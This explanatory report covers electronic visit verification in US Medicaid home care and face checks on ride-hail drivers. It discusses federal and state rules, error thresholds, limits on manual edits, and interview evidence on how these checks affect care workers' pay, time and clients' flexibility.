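# Mandated automated verification of workers: visit checks in home care, face checks on drivers, and what they imply for consent

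## What mandated automated verification is and how it can shift power and burdens

Mandated automated verification is a machine check of identity, place or time that a worker must pass to get paid or to keep working. In the United States, federal law requires electronic visit verification (EVV), an electronic record of each visit, for personal care and home health services funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For drivers and couriers who find work through apps such as Uber, the check is a photograph they take of themselves, which software compares with one on file.

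A home care shift shows how such a check can go wrong. Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, interviewed eight care workers and 12 clients, the disabled people who receive the care, in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. Their combined accounts describe a shift like this one. The worker arrives on time. Her client needs the toilet, but the worker has to log in first, because a late log-in also throws off the log-out. She calls the EVV number from the client's landline and gets a busy signal. On the second try she gets through, enters her own ID number and the client's, and presses 1 to start the shift. The system reads back the wrong time. She has to correct it through an online form, which interviewees found laborious, or chase the agency's office staff until they correct it. If nobody does, she is underpaid and can't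 look up her past log-ins to show why. GPS devices sometimes placed the visit in the house next door, and one client said that tracking errors delayed pay by one to three weeks.

The study covered only twenty people, some of whom the researchers found through unions and disability groups, so it can't establish how often shifts go like this. It does give good evidence of how the failures happen and who has to fix them.

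### Checks that decide and checks that inform

Under mandated automated verification, a worker's pay or access stops unless a check succeeds, and a person gets involved afterwards, if at all. Many other workplace tools only collect data. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts and interviewed ten employees and managers about tools that track productivity, location and computer activity. A manager who receives such data may ignore it, ask about it or discipline someone over it.

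*Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, a set of official answers from Wisconsin's Department of Health Services, explains that the state denies claims without a verified visit. Workers can check in with an app, which takes a GPS reading that is "informational only". If the worker is more than a quarter of a mile from a known address, the software may flag the visit, but it still counts and the state still pays. However, the app won't record a visit unless the phone's location setting is on, so workers who use it can't keep their location private.

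### The four steps

Checks on care workers and checks on drivers run through the same four steps: capture, comparison, the handling of failures, and the consequence.

**Capture.** The worker supplies a photograph, a location, a time or a combination of these. Wisconsin requires six facts about each visit: who gave the service, who received it, what it was, where it took place, the date, and the start and end times. Workers can report through a phone app, by calling from the client's landline, or by using a small device fixed in the client's home, which generates codes that the worker phones in later.

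Software compares the new data with a stored record. It checks a face against an earlier photograph, and a location usually against the client's address, sometimes with a geofence around it. In Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*, Virginia Eubanks describes a geofence as the maximum distance from the client's home at which a worker may clock in or out. Two of her sources call electronic visit verification (EVV) an "invisible dog fence for humans". To check hours, Wisconsin adds up the day's visits, converts them into billing units and checks that the agency has not billed for more.

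**Handling of failures.** In Wisconsin, when a visit record is missing or contains an error, an administrator at the care agency enters or corrects it by hand and must keep documents that support the change. The state's Inspector General monitors these manual edits, so even an honest correction can draw scrutiny. For *Wage Theft and Technology in the Home Care Context* (2024), Ming, Gong and colleagues interviewed a New York bookkeeper who spends at least an hour a day contacting workers and clients about gaps in the records. Some gaps come from forgotten clock-outs and others from clock-outs that the system missed. Human involvement counts as human review only if the person has the information, time and authority to overturn the machine's result.

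A Wisconsin agency that bills for an unrecorded visit receives the message "EVV system visit not found" and isn't paid until it fixes the record and resubmits the claim. A payment rule that automatically denies such claims is called a hard edit. The equivalent on a driving or delivery platform is deactivation, which means suspending or closing the worker's account. A failed check can also prompt an investigation, and the penalty may affect someone other than the worker. PPL's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* (2025), a notice from a company that handles payroll for clients who choose and manage their own care workers, warns that a worker who turns GPS off "will be marked as not following the rules". After repeated problems, the client could lose the option of managing their own care, known as self-direction.

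### False rejection, false acceptance and the threshold

A false rejection is a failed check on a worker who is who, and where, they say they are. A false acceptance is a passed check on a person or visit that should have failed. Face verification, the comparison of a new photograph with one stored image, shows most clearly how the two errors are linked. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, *s*, and the operator chooses a threshold, *T*. A score at or above *T* passes. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines two error rates for such comparisons:

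- False non-match rate: the share of same-person pairs with *s* < *T*.
- False match rate: the share of different-person pairs with *s* ≥ *T*.

Raising the threshold *T* blocks some impostors who used to pass, but also some genuine workers whose photographs were dim or badly angled. Lowering it lets both groups back in. A better algorithm or camera can reduce both errors, but with a given algorithm and camera, an operator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The setting is a policy choice, as NIST says. Operators tend to apply a single threshold to everyone, but error rates differ between demographic groups, so the same threshold can be stricter on some workers than on others.

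Security engineers usually set the threshold high. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to government online services, allow no more than one false match in 10,000 but recommend only that the false non-match rate stay under 5 per cent. The guidelines justify favouring security on the ground that a wrongly rejected person can often try again or use another method, and they require the service to offer a non-biometric alternative in every case. An employer or platform that copies the strict threshold without the alternative denies workers the protection that made the threshold tolerable.

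Suppose a platform runs 1,000 face checks, 990 on genuine account holders and ten on impostors, with a false non-match rate of 5 per cent. About 50 genuine workers fail. Even if the software catches all ten impostors, five out of every six people it rejects are genuine. At a rate of 0.5 per cent the share falls to one in three, which is still far too high to treat a failed check as proof of cheating. A second attempt helps if the first photograph was blurred, but much less if the stored photograph is out of date, because the same mismatch comes up each time.

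Location checks have the same trade-off, but the threshold is a distance instead of a score. One worker told Miller and colleagues that she had to log in within 100 feet of a specific spot, while Wisconsin's threshold for a flag is 1,320 feet. A wider radius avoids flagging honest workers whose phones place them next door, but it also lets through someone parked down the road. Time windows have the same trade-off, which is why several interviewees asked for five, ten or 15 minutes' grace at each end of a shift.

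### Burden and power

Burden means the loss of time and money, the stress, the risk and the duty to prove innocence that a check puts on the people who go through it. Power means control over the check, which covers who sets the rule, who sees the data, who corrects errors and who can refuse. An outsider can look for a sign of each.

| Element | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Burden: time | Unpaid minutes that workers spend on checks and corrections |
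| Burden: money | Days between a failed check and full payment |
| Burden: stress | Care or driving that workers rush or interrupt to satisfy the check |
| Burden: risk | Workers who lose jobs, or clients who lose services, after failed checks |
| Burden: duty to prove innocence | Extra records that workers keep in self-defence |
| Power: setting the rule | Who can change the threshold, distance or time window |
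| Power: seeing the data | Whether workers can look up their own records |
| Power: correcting errors | Who can edit a record, and whether the worker can see the edit |
| Power: refusing | What happens to a worker who says no |

The duty to prove innocence is the least familiar of these. A paper timesheet is generally accepted unless somebody challenges it, but under a hard edit, a missing record means no payment until somebody shows that the work took place. One worker in the study by Ming and colleagues took weekly screenshots of her hours and handed in a second, paper timesheet besides her normal reporting, though nobody had told her to. Budgets rarely account for such effort. Wisconsin's Department of Health Services, for example, lets agencies bill only for direct care, so Medicaid pays nothing extra for time spent entering visits.

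Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, which drew on interviews with advocates, activists and twenty workers and clients, found that these systems shift significant, unacknowledged burdens onto clients as well as workers. This is partly because a care worker's location during a shift is normally the client's location, so, as Data & Society's *When Verification is Also Surveillance* points out, a system that monitors the worker also monitors the client.

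Access to the data varies widely. The interviewees in Ohio, Illinois and Texas could not check old log-ins. Wisconsin's app shows workers their last seven days of visits, while the agency sees check-ins almost as they happen, and the state and the payer also receive the data. Commercial products can share data more widely. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) tested nine widely used platforms and found that all nine sent identifying details, such as names or email addresses, to outside companies. Only two of the nine firms named any of the recipients in their public documents. These were general workplace products, so the result may not apply to EVV, but it is a reason to check whether each EVV system shares data in this way.

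The two ideas matter most together. Whoever sets a threshold decides how many honest people fail, and if those people bear all the consequences, the rule-setter has little reason to loosen it. This problem is slightly smaller in Wisconsin because the agency also goes unpaid and so wants the record fixed, but the state, which wrote the rule, loses nothing.

### The case for verification

The case for mandated verification usually starts with public money. The federal health department's Inspector General opened more than 200 investigations into fraud and patient harm or neglect in Medicaid personal care between late 2012 and 2016, and taxpayers have a fair claim to know that the visits took place. But the expected savings were modest. Miller and colleagues report a Congressional Budget Office projection of $290 million over ten years and an estimate of 4.8 million people affected, or about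 six dollars per person per year.

Passenger safety is a separate and probably stronger argument. A platform can vet a driver's licence and criminal record, but this doesn't protect passengers if the driver lends the account to someone the platform hasn't vetted. A face check at the start of work directly addresses this problem.

Some clients cannot supervise the people who look after them. One interviewee described a 90-year-old neighbour with Alzheimer's disease who could not remember whether his care worker had come. His daughter valued electronic visit verification (EVV) because it let her know that someone had been there, and few of the objections to EVV carry much weight in their case.

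Honest workers can benefit too. An Ohio client said that a clock-in protects workers by proving they are not committing fraud. An accurate record of hours would also help workers claim unpaid wages from their employers, provided they can see the record. In a 2008 survey of New York City home care workers, which Ming and colleagues cite, 90 per cent reported working while not clocked in.

Paper timesheets were not especially accurate either. Workers told Miller and colleagues that they used to write down the scheduled hours even when a client had asked them to come later, or when they had stayed an extra quarter of an hour to finish a job. Clients saw this as ordinary flexibility, but an auditor would see a false record. Any accurate system would limit that flexibility. How much it does so depends on the time windows, the distances and the means of correction, which are all design choices.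 The same Ohio client said nobody minded a clock-in, but she objected to GPS tracking, which the state had chosen and federal law did not require.

### Consent, opt-outs and consultation

Workers consent to a check when they understand it and agree to it while free to refuse. Sum and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, conclude that unequal power and poor transparency make this difficult at work. The same difficulty arises in data protection law.

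An opt-out is meaningful if it lets the worker prove the same fact another way without losing pay, time, hours or standing. Wisconsin's code-generating device shows how hard this is to achieve. It spares the worker a GPS reading, but the state ranks it as the most cumbersome and error-prone method.

Consultation lets workers or their representatives change a system before it is imposed. Complaining afterwards is not consultation, and some of the people who spoke to Miller and colleagues had taken their concerns to state policymakers with little effect.

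## Electronic visit verification in US home care: the law and the daily procedure

Federal law makes electronic visit verification (EVV) a condition of states' Medicaid funding. State payment rules and agency practice, not federal law, can cause a care worker to lose pay when her phone fails. The state payment rules became stricter in 2025 and 2026.

### Personal care and who manages it

Medicaid personal care helps disabled and older people live at home instead of in a nursing home. The usual tasks are help with eating, bathing, dressing and moving around, as well as cooking, light housework and shopping, according to the *Ohio Focused Program Integrity Review* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. EVV also covers home health care, a smaller benefit that pays for skilled nursing at home. KFF, a health policy research organisation,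 estimates that 4.5 million people used Medicaid home care in 2021, compared with 1.4 million who used institutional long-term care. Ohio's Medicaid programme spent about $3.7 billion on personal care for 79,079 people in the 2023 financial year, or roughly $47,000 each.

In agency-managed care, a company hires and pays the worker and bills Medicaid. In client-directed care, or self-direction, the client (or a representative) hires, trains and fires the worker, and a payroll company such as PPL handles the wages. Some programmes let clients hire relatives. Of the 12 clients Miller and colleagues interviewed, eight directed all their own care, one relied on an agency and three did both. One of those who did both had started hiring privately after two of her three agency workers quit and the agency could not replace them.

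When an EVV record needs correcting, an agency has office staff who can do it, but a client who employs her own worker may have only a helpline to call.

Congress mandated electronic visit verification (EVV) in 2016, after a decade of warnings. From 2006 onwards, the federal health department's Inspector General reported weak controls on personal care, where people work by the hour in private homes, mostly with no supervisor present. *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, reports that personal care accounted for 12 per cent of the cases that state Medicaid fraud units investigated in 2015. Earlier in 2016, an advisory from the Inspector General's office had suggested background checks, a register of workers with a unique number for each, and claims that identify the worker and the dates of service.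 The mandate addressed the last of these suggestions but left out background checks, so an EVV record can show that a worker arrived on time even if nobody has vetted them.

### What section 12006 requires

Section 12006 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2016, mandates electronic visit verification (EVV). It defines an EVV system as one that electronically verifies the same six facts that Wisconsin collects about each visit: the type of service, who provides it, who receives it, the date, the location, and the start and end times.

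The section does not mention GPS, phones, geofences or biometrics, and it expressly does not require a "particular or uniform" system. According to MACPAC, CMS guidance on the location requirement accepts a record of where the service begins and ends, so a state need not track the worker and client in between, for example on a trip to the supermarket. CMS also excludes group homes with round-the-clock staff, where one worker may be helping several residents at once.

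States must consult care agencies to ensure that the system is "minimally burdensome", takes account of existing practice and meets federal health privacy rules. They must also offer workers training. A separate clause covers the views of workers and clients. The Act doesn't define "minimally burdensome" or specify whose burden counts. The Minnesota Legislature's *2022 Minnesota Statutes* (2022) partly fill this gap by naming both the provider and the person who receives the service.

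Federal oversight of this standard looks limited. CMS's *Electronic Visit Verification Compliance Survey* gives each state 1,500 characters, perhaps 250 words, to describe how it kept the burden minimal. States that already ran EVV for both personal care and home health when the Act passed can tick "not applicable", because Congress exempted them. Terzaghi's *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026), a presentation for the National Alliance for Care at Home, explains that the trade association still wants the Government Accountability Office to establish whether state systems meet the standard and whether they have saved any money.

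The federal government pays a percentage of each state's Medicaid costs, and it reduces that percentage for personal care and home health services if the state does not require EVV for them. Congress first set the personal care deadline at January 2019, then in 2018 moved it to January 2020. The home health deadline stayed at January 2023.

| Year | Cut for personal care (percentage points) | Cut for home health (percentage points) |
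|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.25 | none |
| 2021 | 0.5 | none |
| 2022 | 0.75 | none |
| 2023 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2027 onwards | 1 | 1 |

One percentage point is about $37 million a year for a personal care programme the size of Ohio's. A state could postpone the first cut by up to a year if it had made a good-faith effort and faced unavoidable delays. By March 2020, 49 states had obtained that extension for personal care, and only Tennessee had not applied.

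The federal government also pays 90 per cent of the cost of designing and installing an EVV system and 75 per cent of the cost of running it, but only if the state or its contractor operates it. The Act lets states leave the choice of software to agencies, but this funding gives them a financial incentive to use a central system.

All these penalties apply only to states. Section 12006 does not require a state to refuse an agency's claim because a visit record is missing, and as Terzaghi notes, states decide their own penalties for care agencies. Congress also added that nothing in the section should limit a client's choice of care worker or "impede the manner in which care is delivered". This is only an instruction on how to read the Act, and it does not forbid a state to impose such limits itself.

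### One visit, from clock-in to payment

The procedure starts well before the visit. An Ohio care agency opens a state account, enrols as a Medicaid provider, completes EVV training and registers with the state's software company, according to the Ohio Department of Medicaid. Workers and clients who plan to clock in by phone must also verify the number with the state. Someone must also enter each client's authorised services. Until a fix in April 2026, Ohio's software would not accept a service that had begun before the client's record existed, and workers could not correct this themselves.

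The worker identifies herself on arrival. Miller and colleagues found that she might need an ID number for the EVV system, a Medicaid number or both, and often a number for the client as well. Some clients' number was their Social Security number, which they disliked giving out. If the worker mistypes a digit, she or the agency's office has to correct the record, and interviewees wanted an easier way to make corrections.

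She then clocks in by app or landline, as in Wisconsin, or through a web page or a state-supplied device. Ohio's device was a smartphone with most of its functions switched off. If there is no signal, software can store the visit and send it later. In New Mexico, tablets hold up to seven days of visits, so a worker needs the internet only once a week. Without such storage, the worker has to report her hours for somebody to enter as a manual edit. Devices can also be slow. One worker's state-issued device took two or three minutes to clock her out, and she had to change the time herself on a maintenance website.

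The location check depends on the method. With a landline, the phone number is the evidence that the worker is in the client's home. An app takes a GPS reading, which the system can compare with a list of approved places. Some programmes also check the voice of the worker, the client or both. One worker's phone sometimes failed to pick up the voice of her client, who had a speech impairment. She then had to use the web version, which her training had barely covered.

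At the end of the shift, the worker clocks out and enters a code for the service. Bathing, feeding and the other personal care tasks share one code. Some clients then sign or give a voice confirmation. If a shift runs past midnight or moves to a slightly different billing code, the worker may have to clock out and back in while still working. Terzaghi suggests that software should do this automatically.

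The record now goes to the state's aggregator, a central database of visits. Ohio agencies that use their own software must send each new or edited visit there within 24 hours of entry. The software company is responsible for fixing any outage or programming error at this stage, and the worker may not know about the problem until her pay is late. The Ohio Department of Medicaid lists several faults that its contractor fixed in April 2026. One produced the wrong number of billing units when the system recorded the clock-in and clock-out in different time zones. Another sometimes forced users out of the system when they changed their view of the screen used to correct visits.

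Separately, the agency sends a claim for payment to Medicaid, or to the private insurer that manages care for the state. A computer looks for a visit record that matches the claim. Ohio requires some of its insurers to check the date, time and duration. Even a perfectly recorded visit can produce a mismatch, for instance because Medicaid pays in 15-minute units and visits don't end on the quarter-hour. Missouri, Pennsylvania and Virginia have policies for the leftover minutes. The agency's billing staff have to find the mismatch, correct the record or the claim, and send it again. CMS does not prescribe a matching method, so an agency that deals with several insurers may face several methods. Terzaghi asks states for one consistent method and for clear denial messages.

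If the match succeeds, Medicaid pays the agency, which pays the worker. If it fails under a hard edit, Medicaid doesn't pay until someone fixes the mismatch. The worker has very little control then. She can retype an ID number, but she can't fix a time-zone error or resubmit a claim.

### What states added

Much of what workers and clients object to in EVV goes beyond the federal minimum.

| Feature | Federal law | Example |
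|---|---|---|
| Location at the start and end of the service | Required | Every state with a compliant system |
| GPS | Allowed, not required | Ohio proposed it for all EVV in 2026 |
| Places that the state or agency must approve in advance | Not required | Common among clients in Ohio, Illinois and Texas |
| Voice or other biometric check | Not required | Some clients in the same three states |
| Clocking out for trips outside the home | Not required | Illinois |
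| Denial of claims with no matching visit | Not required | Ohio, Texas, North Carolina, Missouri |
| Minimum share of visits verified electronically | Not required | New Jersey from January 2027 |

Illinois introduced EVV in one of its home care programmes in 2014, before there was any federal mandate. Its preferred method is the landline, which protects privacy by avoiding GPS but doesn't make the system flexible. Several interviewees there told Miller and colleagues that a worker had to clock out before leaving the house with a client and clock in again on arrival, and that the state didn't pay for the journey.

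Texas has required EVV for most home care since 2015. Under its "open vendor" model, the state contracts with at least one software company but lets agencies keep a system they already use. Texas HHSC's *Fraud Waste and Abuse* (2024), a chapter of the state health department's handbook, warns that breaking EVV rules could lead to a referral for a fraud investigation. The warning also applies to clients who employ their own workers, so a disabled person who hires a neighbour to help her dress must follow the rules too.

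Ohio chose a single contractor and started more gently. Agencies could use the system from January 2018 but did not have to comply until July. After feedback from agencies, the state also planned to increase the number of non-English languages in the system from five to 12. In mid-2026, however, the Ohio Department of Medicaid was reviewing comments on proposed rules that would make GPS compulsory for every provider using EVV and extend EVV to live-in carers, whom it had previously exempted.

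Requiring pre-approved locations also limits where clients can go. A client's care plan usually sets where a worker may help her, and someone must register each place with the EVV system before a worker can clock in there. Clients said registration took too long for them to change plans at short notice. Some clients could receive care anywhere, but the system still required shifts to begin and end at home. This makes it hard for a client to be at her job if her workers change shifts in the middle of the afternoon.

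States have defended their freedom to add these features. When a draft successor to the Cures Act included a ban on geolocation and biometrics in EVV, the National Association of Medicaid Directors (NAMD) and its sister associations asked lawmakers to remove the ban (NAMD, *State Associations Request Removal of EVV GPS Ban*). *Medicaid HCBS Program Integrity*, by ADvancing States (2026) and two other associations of state agencies, recommends that systems confirm the worker's identity with biometrics, an ID check or challenge questions, and automatically hold suspicious visits for review before payment.

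Their argument is reasonable. An ID number and a phone in the right place don't prove that the worker is holding the phone, so a friend could clock in for them. The same brief acknowledges concerns about civil rights, privacy and access, and recommends a choice of technologies and strict limits on who sees the data. However, a biometric check also adds another step that an honest worker can fail, and as the client with the speech impairment found, the failures will affect some people more than others.

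### Tighter enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Terzaghi reports that CMS has encouraged states to adopt hard edits, and that Ohio, North Carolina and Texas have them. Missouri adopted them for visits from 1 April 2026. Its Medicaid programme told agencies that it would deny any claim without a matching visit in the state aggregator, and that the effect would show in their 24 April payment.

CMS also measures how well each state matches visits to claims, but its indicator can rise when a state stops paying for genuine visits. The indicator is the share of paid claims that have a complete matching visit record. A state might have 1,000 genuine visits, 50 of which have no record because of technical faults. If it pays for all of them, it scores 95 per cent. If it adopts a hard edit and nobody repairs the 50 missing records, it pays only the 950 matching claims and scores 100 per cent.

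In its April 2026 review, CMS found no breach of federal requirements in Ohio's oversight of personal care, but it encouraged the state to investigate agencies with an "unusually high number" of visits entered or adjusted by hand. It gave Maine nearly identical advice. Ohio does not have to produce a corrective plan, but the Ohio Department of Medicaid has since told agencies that many manual entries may bring more audits and requests for documents.

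States have a strong incentive to take such suggestions seriously. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for California* (2026) reports that CMS held back $3.4 billion from California between May and October 2026, including $2.8 billion for the state's main home care programme. These pauses are separate from the EVV funding cut and much larger. When CMS asked New York State about fraud in home care, the state cited EVV as part of its defence and said that it now required EVV for all services that involve a home visit.

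In September 2026, the New Jersey Department of Human Services announced in *New Jersey Strengthens Oversight of Medicaid Home Care Services* that agencies serving clients through managed care must verify at least 80 per cent of their visits electronically from 1 January 2027. The department said it had found agencies that edited large numbers of visits by hand, which raised concerns about the integrity of the programme. The department will exclude certain circumstances from the calculation.

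### How a limit on manual edits reaches the worker

Under a hard edit, if a worker's phone dies during a shift, the agency must manually edit the visit record to get paid for the visit. Where manual edits are limited, that edit counts against the agency's limit.

Under an 80 per cent rule with no exclusions, an agency that makes 1,000 visits a month can enter or correct at most 200 of them by hand without breaking the rule, even if every visit took place as the workers reported.

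Each visit has a clock-in and a clock-out, and if either fails, the visit needs a manual edit. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the share of visits that need no edit is (1 − *p*)². To keep that share at 80 per cent, *p* can be no higher than about 10.6 per cent. If a worker's phone misses one clock event in eight, only 77 per cent of their visits would need no edit.

In practice, failures cluster because they depend on the age of the phone, the local signal and the client's building. Suppose the agency has ten workers who each make 100 visits. Eight of them need edits on 10 per cent of their visits, while the other two work in a valley with poor reception and need edits on 70 per cent. That makes 220 manual edits in 1,000 visits, and the agency misses the target because of poor reception that is not the two workers' fault.

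A good agency would buy its workers better devices or find software that stores visits offline. But an agency could also warn them about their "compliance", give their hours to somebody else, stop taking clients in the valley, or discourage them from reporting failed clock-ins. Those options may well be cheaper for the agency, and they leave workers with less income or unrecorded hours. A worker may have a legal claim to her wages, but she would have to bring it against the employer that controls the records. The agency can therefore pass its compliance risk on to its workers, even though no state rule is directed at them.

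States have good reason to watch manual edits, since typing in a visit is also the easiest way to invent one. But the percentage of visits edited manually doesn't show which were invented and which were real but typed in because, for example, a battery died. A reviewer who looks into an agency's edits, as CMS recommends, has a chance of telling them apart.

Exclusions help too, if they cover the right failures. Terzaghi proposes excluding visits that no one could verify because of a proven software fault. An agency with 1,000 visits and 250 manual edits, 100 of which follow an outage, has a rate of 75 per cent if the outage counts. If the state removes those 100 visits from the calculation, the rate is 750 out of 900, or 83 per cent, and the agency passes. An outage is easy to prove because the software company has a log of it, but a worker with a cracked phone and a weak signal has much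 less evidence.

New Jersey's rule takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows which of these responses agencies will choose. Large agencies should find the target easiest to meet, because one faulty phone among hundreds barely changes their average. If a state applied the same limit to client-directed care, a client with a single worker could fail to meet it because of one faulty phone.

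## What electronic visit verification has done to care workers and clients

Much of the evidence on how electronic visit verification (EVV) affects people comes from interviews with about sixty care workers and clients. They describe lost minutes, wrong pay and abandoned outings in detail, but the interviews can't show how common these problems are. There is less evidence that EVV drives workers out of home care or keeps clients indoors than there is for its effects on time and pay.

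### Who took part in the research

Miller and colleagues planned to cover three states but got only one interview in Texas, where EVV was still optional in many programmes and the pandemic made recruitment harder, so their findings are mostly about Ohio and Illinois. Interviewees volunteered, and each received a $50 gift card for an hour-long telephone interview. All eight workers had a single client at the time, and several looked after a relative, so they are a poor guide to the experience of workers who hurry between several homes.

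For *Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers* (2020), Gallopyn and Iezzoni interviewed 21 clients and 20 workers about home care in general in the summer of 2018. They had planned no questions about EVV, but thirteen clients and ten workers commented on it anyway, which suggests that it mattered to them. Some of the 23 had never used it, however, so their remarks include expectations as well as experience. The sample also left out people who don't speak English, a serious gap in a workforce with many immigrants.

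Mateescu concluded from her interviews around the country that officials had designed EVV with a poor understanding of how care works in practice. The National Council on Independent Living (NCIL), a grassroots organisation run by disabled people, surveyed EVV users nationwide.

People in two of these studies, in different states, described GPS readings that put them in the wrong place, so a single faulty phone is not a plausible explanation. But the samples probably overstate how often things go wrong. Everyone Miller and colleagues interviewed had run into technical or operational problems, and a worker whose app had never failed would have had less reason to contact a researcher. Neither study compared its interviewees with a matched group who still used paper timesheets.

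### The minutes around a visit

Logging in and out can be slow. Interviewees told Miller and colleagues about calls that dropped, systems that timed out and emergency alerts that took over the phone when a worker needed to log out. Some systems required workers to change their password every 90 days, which made logging in slower on those mornings.

Many workers still had to submit a paper timesheet as well as the electronic record, and somebody had to resolve any differences between the two. One client checked the EVV entry, helped her worker with the timesheet and then completed separate documents for the billing company.

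One client said logging in took three to four minutes, and the same procedure was repeated at the end of the shift. Another imagined a worker with four clients a day. The illustrative calculation below combines their remarks and assumes a five-day week. If each procedure takes *m* minutes and the worker has *n* clients a day, the procedures take *m* × 2 × *n* × 5 minutes a week.

| Illustration | Weekly time on EVV | Value at $13.02 an hour | Part spent logging in |
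|---|---|---|---|
| One client a day | 30 to 40 minutes | $6.51 to $8.68 | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Four clients a day | 2 hours to 2 hours 40 minutes | $26.04 to $34.72 | 60 to 80 minutes |

The wage is the national median for personal care workers in May 2020. For a worker with four clients a day, each extra dollar of hourly pay adds $2.00 to $2.67 to the weekly value. The client may have meant three to four minutes for the whole shift, which would halve every figure.

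Only part of this time is unpaid. If the system records the time when the worker finishes logging in or out, the minutes she spends logging in come before her recorded shift and are unpaid. The minutes she spends logging out fall within the shift, so she is paid for them, but the client gets that much less care. For a worker with four clients a day, the unpaid log-in time is worth about $13 to $17 a week at the 2020 wage.

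The EVV record also omits the time a worker spends making corrections at home in the evening or calling a helpline or the agency's office, though her employer may still owe her wages for it. A correction can also shorten her recorded hours, as it did for the Ohio worker whose device was slow to clock her out.

Workers also finish jobs off the clock. One told Miller and colleagues that she sometimes stopped in the middle of a task to log out, then went back and finished it. She already did unpaid work in the days of paper timesheets, when she would stay an extra quarter of an hour to finish cleaning out the client's fridge. But with EVV she has to interrupt the job, and her client grew anxious about the exact minute she left.

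*Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024) argues that EVV has become a tool for classifying paid and unpaid care more finely. For example, with paper timesheets, the worker cleaning the fridge and her client could treat the last quarter of an hour as part of the visit, whatever the timesheet said. EVV records her as having left work while she is still cleaning.

### Late pay, short pay and missing records

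A single payroll failure can cost a worker more than months of log-ins. LeDanté Walker, a disabled client in Arkansas, bought his care worker an extra phone so that she could use the state's new app. Virginia Eubanks told Marketplace that the worker's first pay didn't arrive, leaving her out $900 for two weeks' work. The worker with four clients in the illustration would take at least six months to lose that much to log-ins and log-outs. Walker had followed the rules, but he spent all his emergency savings to support his care worker.

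Arkansas and its contractor, Palco, replied in July 2021 that the change had been harder than they expected for clients who direct their own care, but that they had solved the problems and workers were getting paid. Late that month, Eubanks was still hearing of workers who had been waiting for money since March. Legal Aid of Arkansas was also still getting many calls about missing pay. Those calls make it doubtful that the problem was over, but without a count of late payments, nobody can tell how much of the problem remained.

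Another client, interviewed by Miller and colleagues in June 2020, said that her worker was owed money for the past three or four pay periods. She had also heard from disability groups that most personal assistants had received the wrong pay, or none, since April. Her account of her own worker is much better evidence than this second-hand claim. The pandemic may also have slowed payroll offices that spring.

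Personal care workers in Ohio earned a median of $11.41 an hour in May 2020, so even a short delay in pay matters. One client reported delays of up to three weeks, which would leave a full-time worker at that wage waiting for about $1,370 before tax.

Some errors are smaller and harder to prove. An Illinois worker wrote down the times the system read back to her and got a chart for converting minutes into fractions of an hour, but her pay still never matched. Another worker, who sat on a union bargaining committee, said officials had told it that the payroll system was too old to print hours on a paycheck. She didn't believe this and suspected the officials wanted to stop workers from checking.

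The study offers no other evidence of such a motive. Whatever the reason, a worker whose paycheck omits some of her hours can see that the total looks low but can't tell which shift is missing. Interviewees also couldn't look up old log-ins, so they had to keep their own notes to have any evidence.

*Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) investigates how home care workers and their advocates could collect and use data to improve working conditions, and warns that such data can expose sensitive information about vulnerable workers and clients. A private log of hours would help with a pay dispute, but adding addresses and tasks to it would recreate much of what people dislike about EVV.

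### Workers who quit or lost their jobs

Several clients told Miller and colleagues about workers who had left because of EVV. One worker, who was living in a shelter after suffering domestic violence, quit because she feared that the app captured her location even when she wasn't using it. Another threatened to quit if she had to enter her client's Social Security number. Officials found her a workaround, but she later left because entering visits on a computer took too long.

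A third worker was legally blind and deaf in one ear. Her client said that EVV officials never tried to find an accommodation for her, and that she lost her job for failing to report her hours correctly. Unlike the others, she did not choose to leave. The client valued her, and the complaint was about her reporting, not her care.

These accounts come from clients, who may not know all of a worker's reasons, but they are specific enough to be credible as individual cases. It is much harder to say how many workers leave. One client thought at least 70 per cent of the workers she knew were leaving because of pay and problems with EVV, but her figure does not separate the two, and home care was short of workers before EVV arrived. Another client had been looking for an extra worker through an agency for more than three months and said only that EVV was not making the job more attractive.

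NCIL (2020) goes further and states that EVV has caused significant worker shortages, mainly because workers don't want the government to watch them. A survey of EVV users can show that they believe this, but to test it, researchers would need to compare the change in turnover after EVV was introduced with the change over the same period in places that had not yet adopted it. Suppose annual turnover rose from 50 to 58 per cent in a state that introduced EVV and from 50 to 55 per cent in a similar state that didn't. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the best estimate of EVV's effect would be three percentage points, not eight.

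States started at different times, which helps with such a comparison, and their visit records provide a lot of data. Researchers have also used these records for other purposes. In *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument*, Wachira and Kiriama (2026) looked for anomalies in visits by several Massachusetts agencies, but they were studying fraud, not turnover. Matching similar records to payroll could show how many hours workers lose to failed clock-ins and whether those who lose the most leave first.

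### Clients who have to wait

The clearest case of EVV delaying care is the client who needs the toilet while her worker logs in. Other clients said their workers felt rushed throughout the visit because they worried a mistake in logging in or out would delay their pay.

More often, the clients in these studies complained about lost flexibility. Seven of the 13 clients who discussed EVV with Gallopyn and Iezzoni said it made their arrangements with workers less flexible. One had an autoimmune condition and needed workers to stay much longer on some days than on others. She also thought it wrong to make a worker clock out for leaving ten minutes early after taking two buses to reach her. Another client wanted workers to leave when they finished, and expected that EVV would have kept them sitting there to fill the hours.

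Burns, Hamblin and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for job quality?*, found a similar conflict in British home care between clock time and what they call nature's time. The body's needs don't follow a schedule, so a fixed three-hour visit can be too long on Tuesday and too short on Wednesday, even if the weekly total is right.

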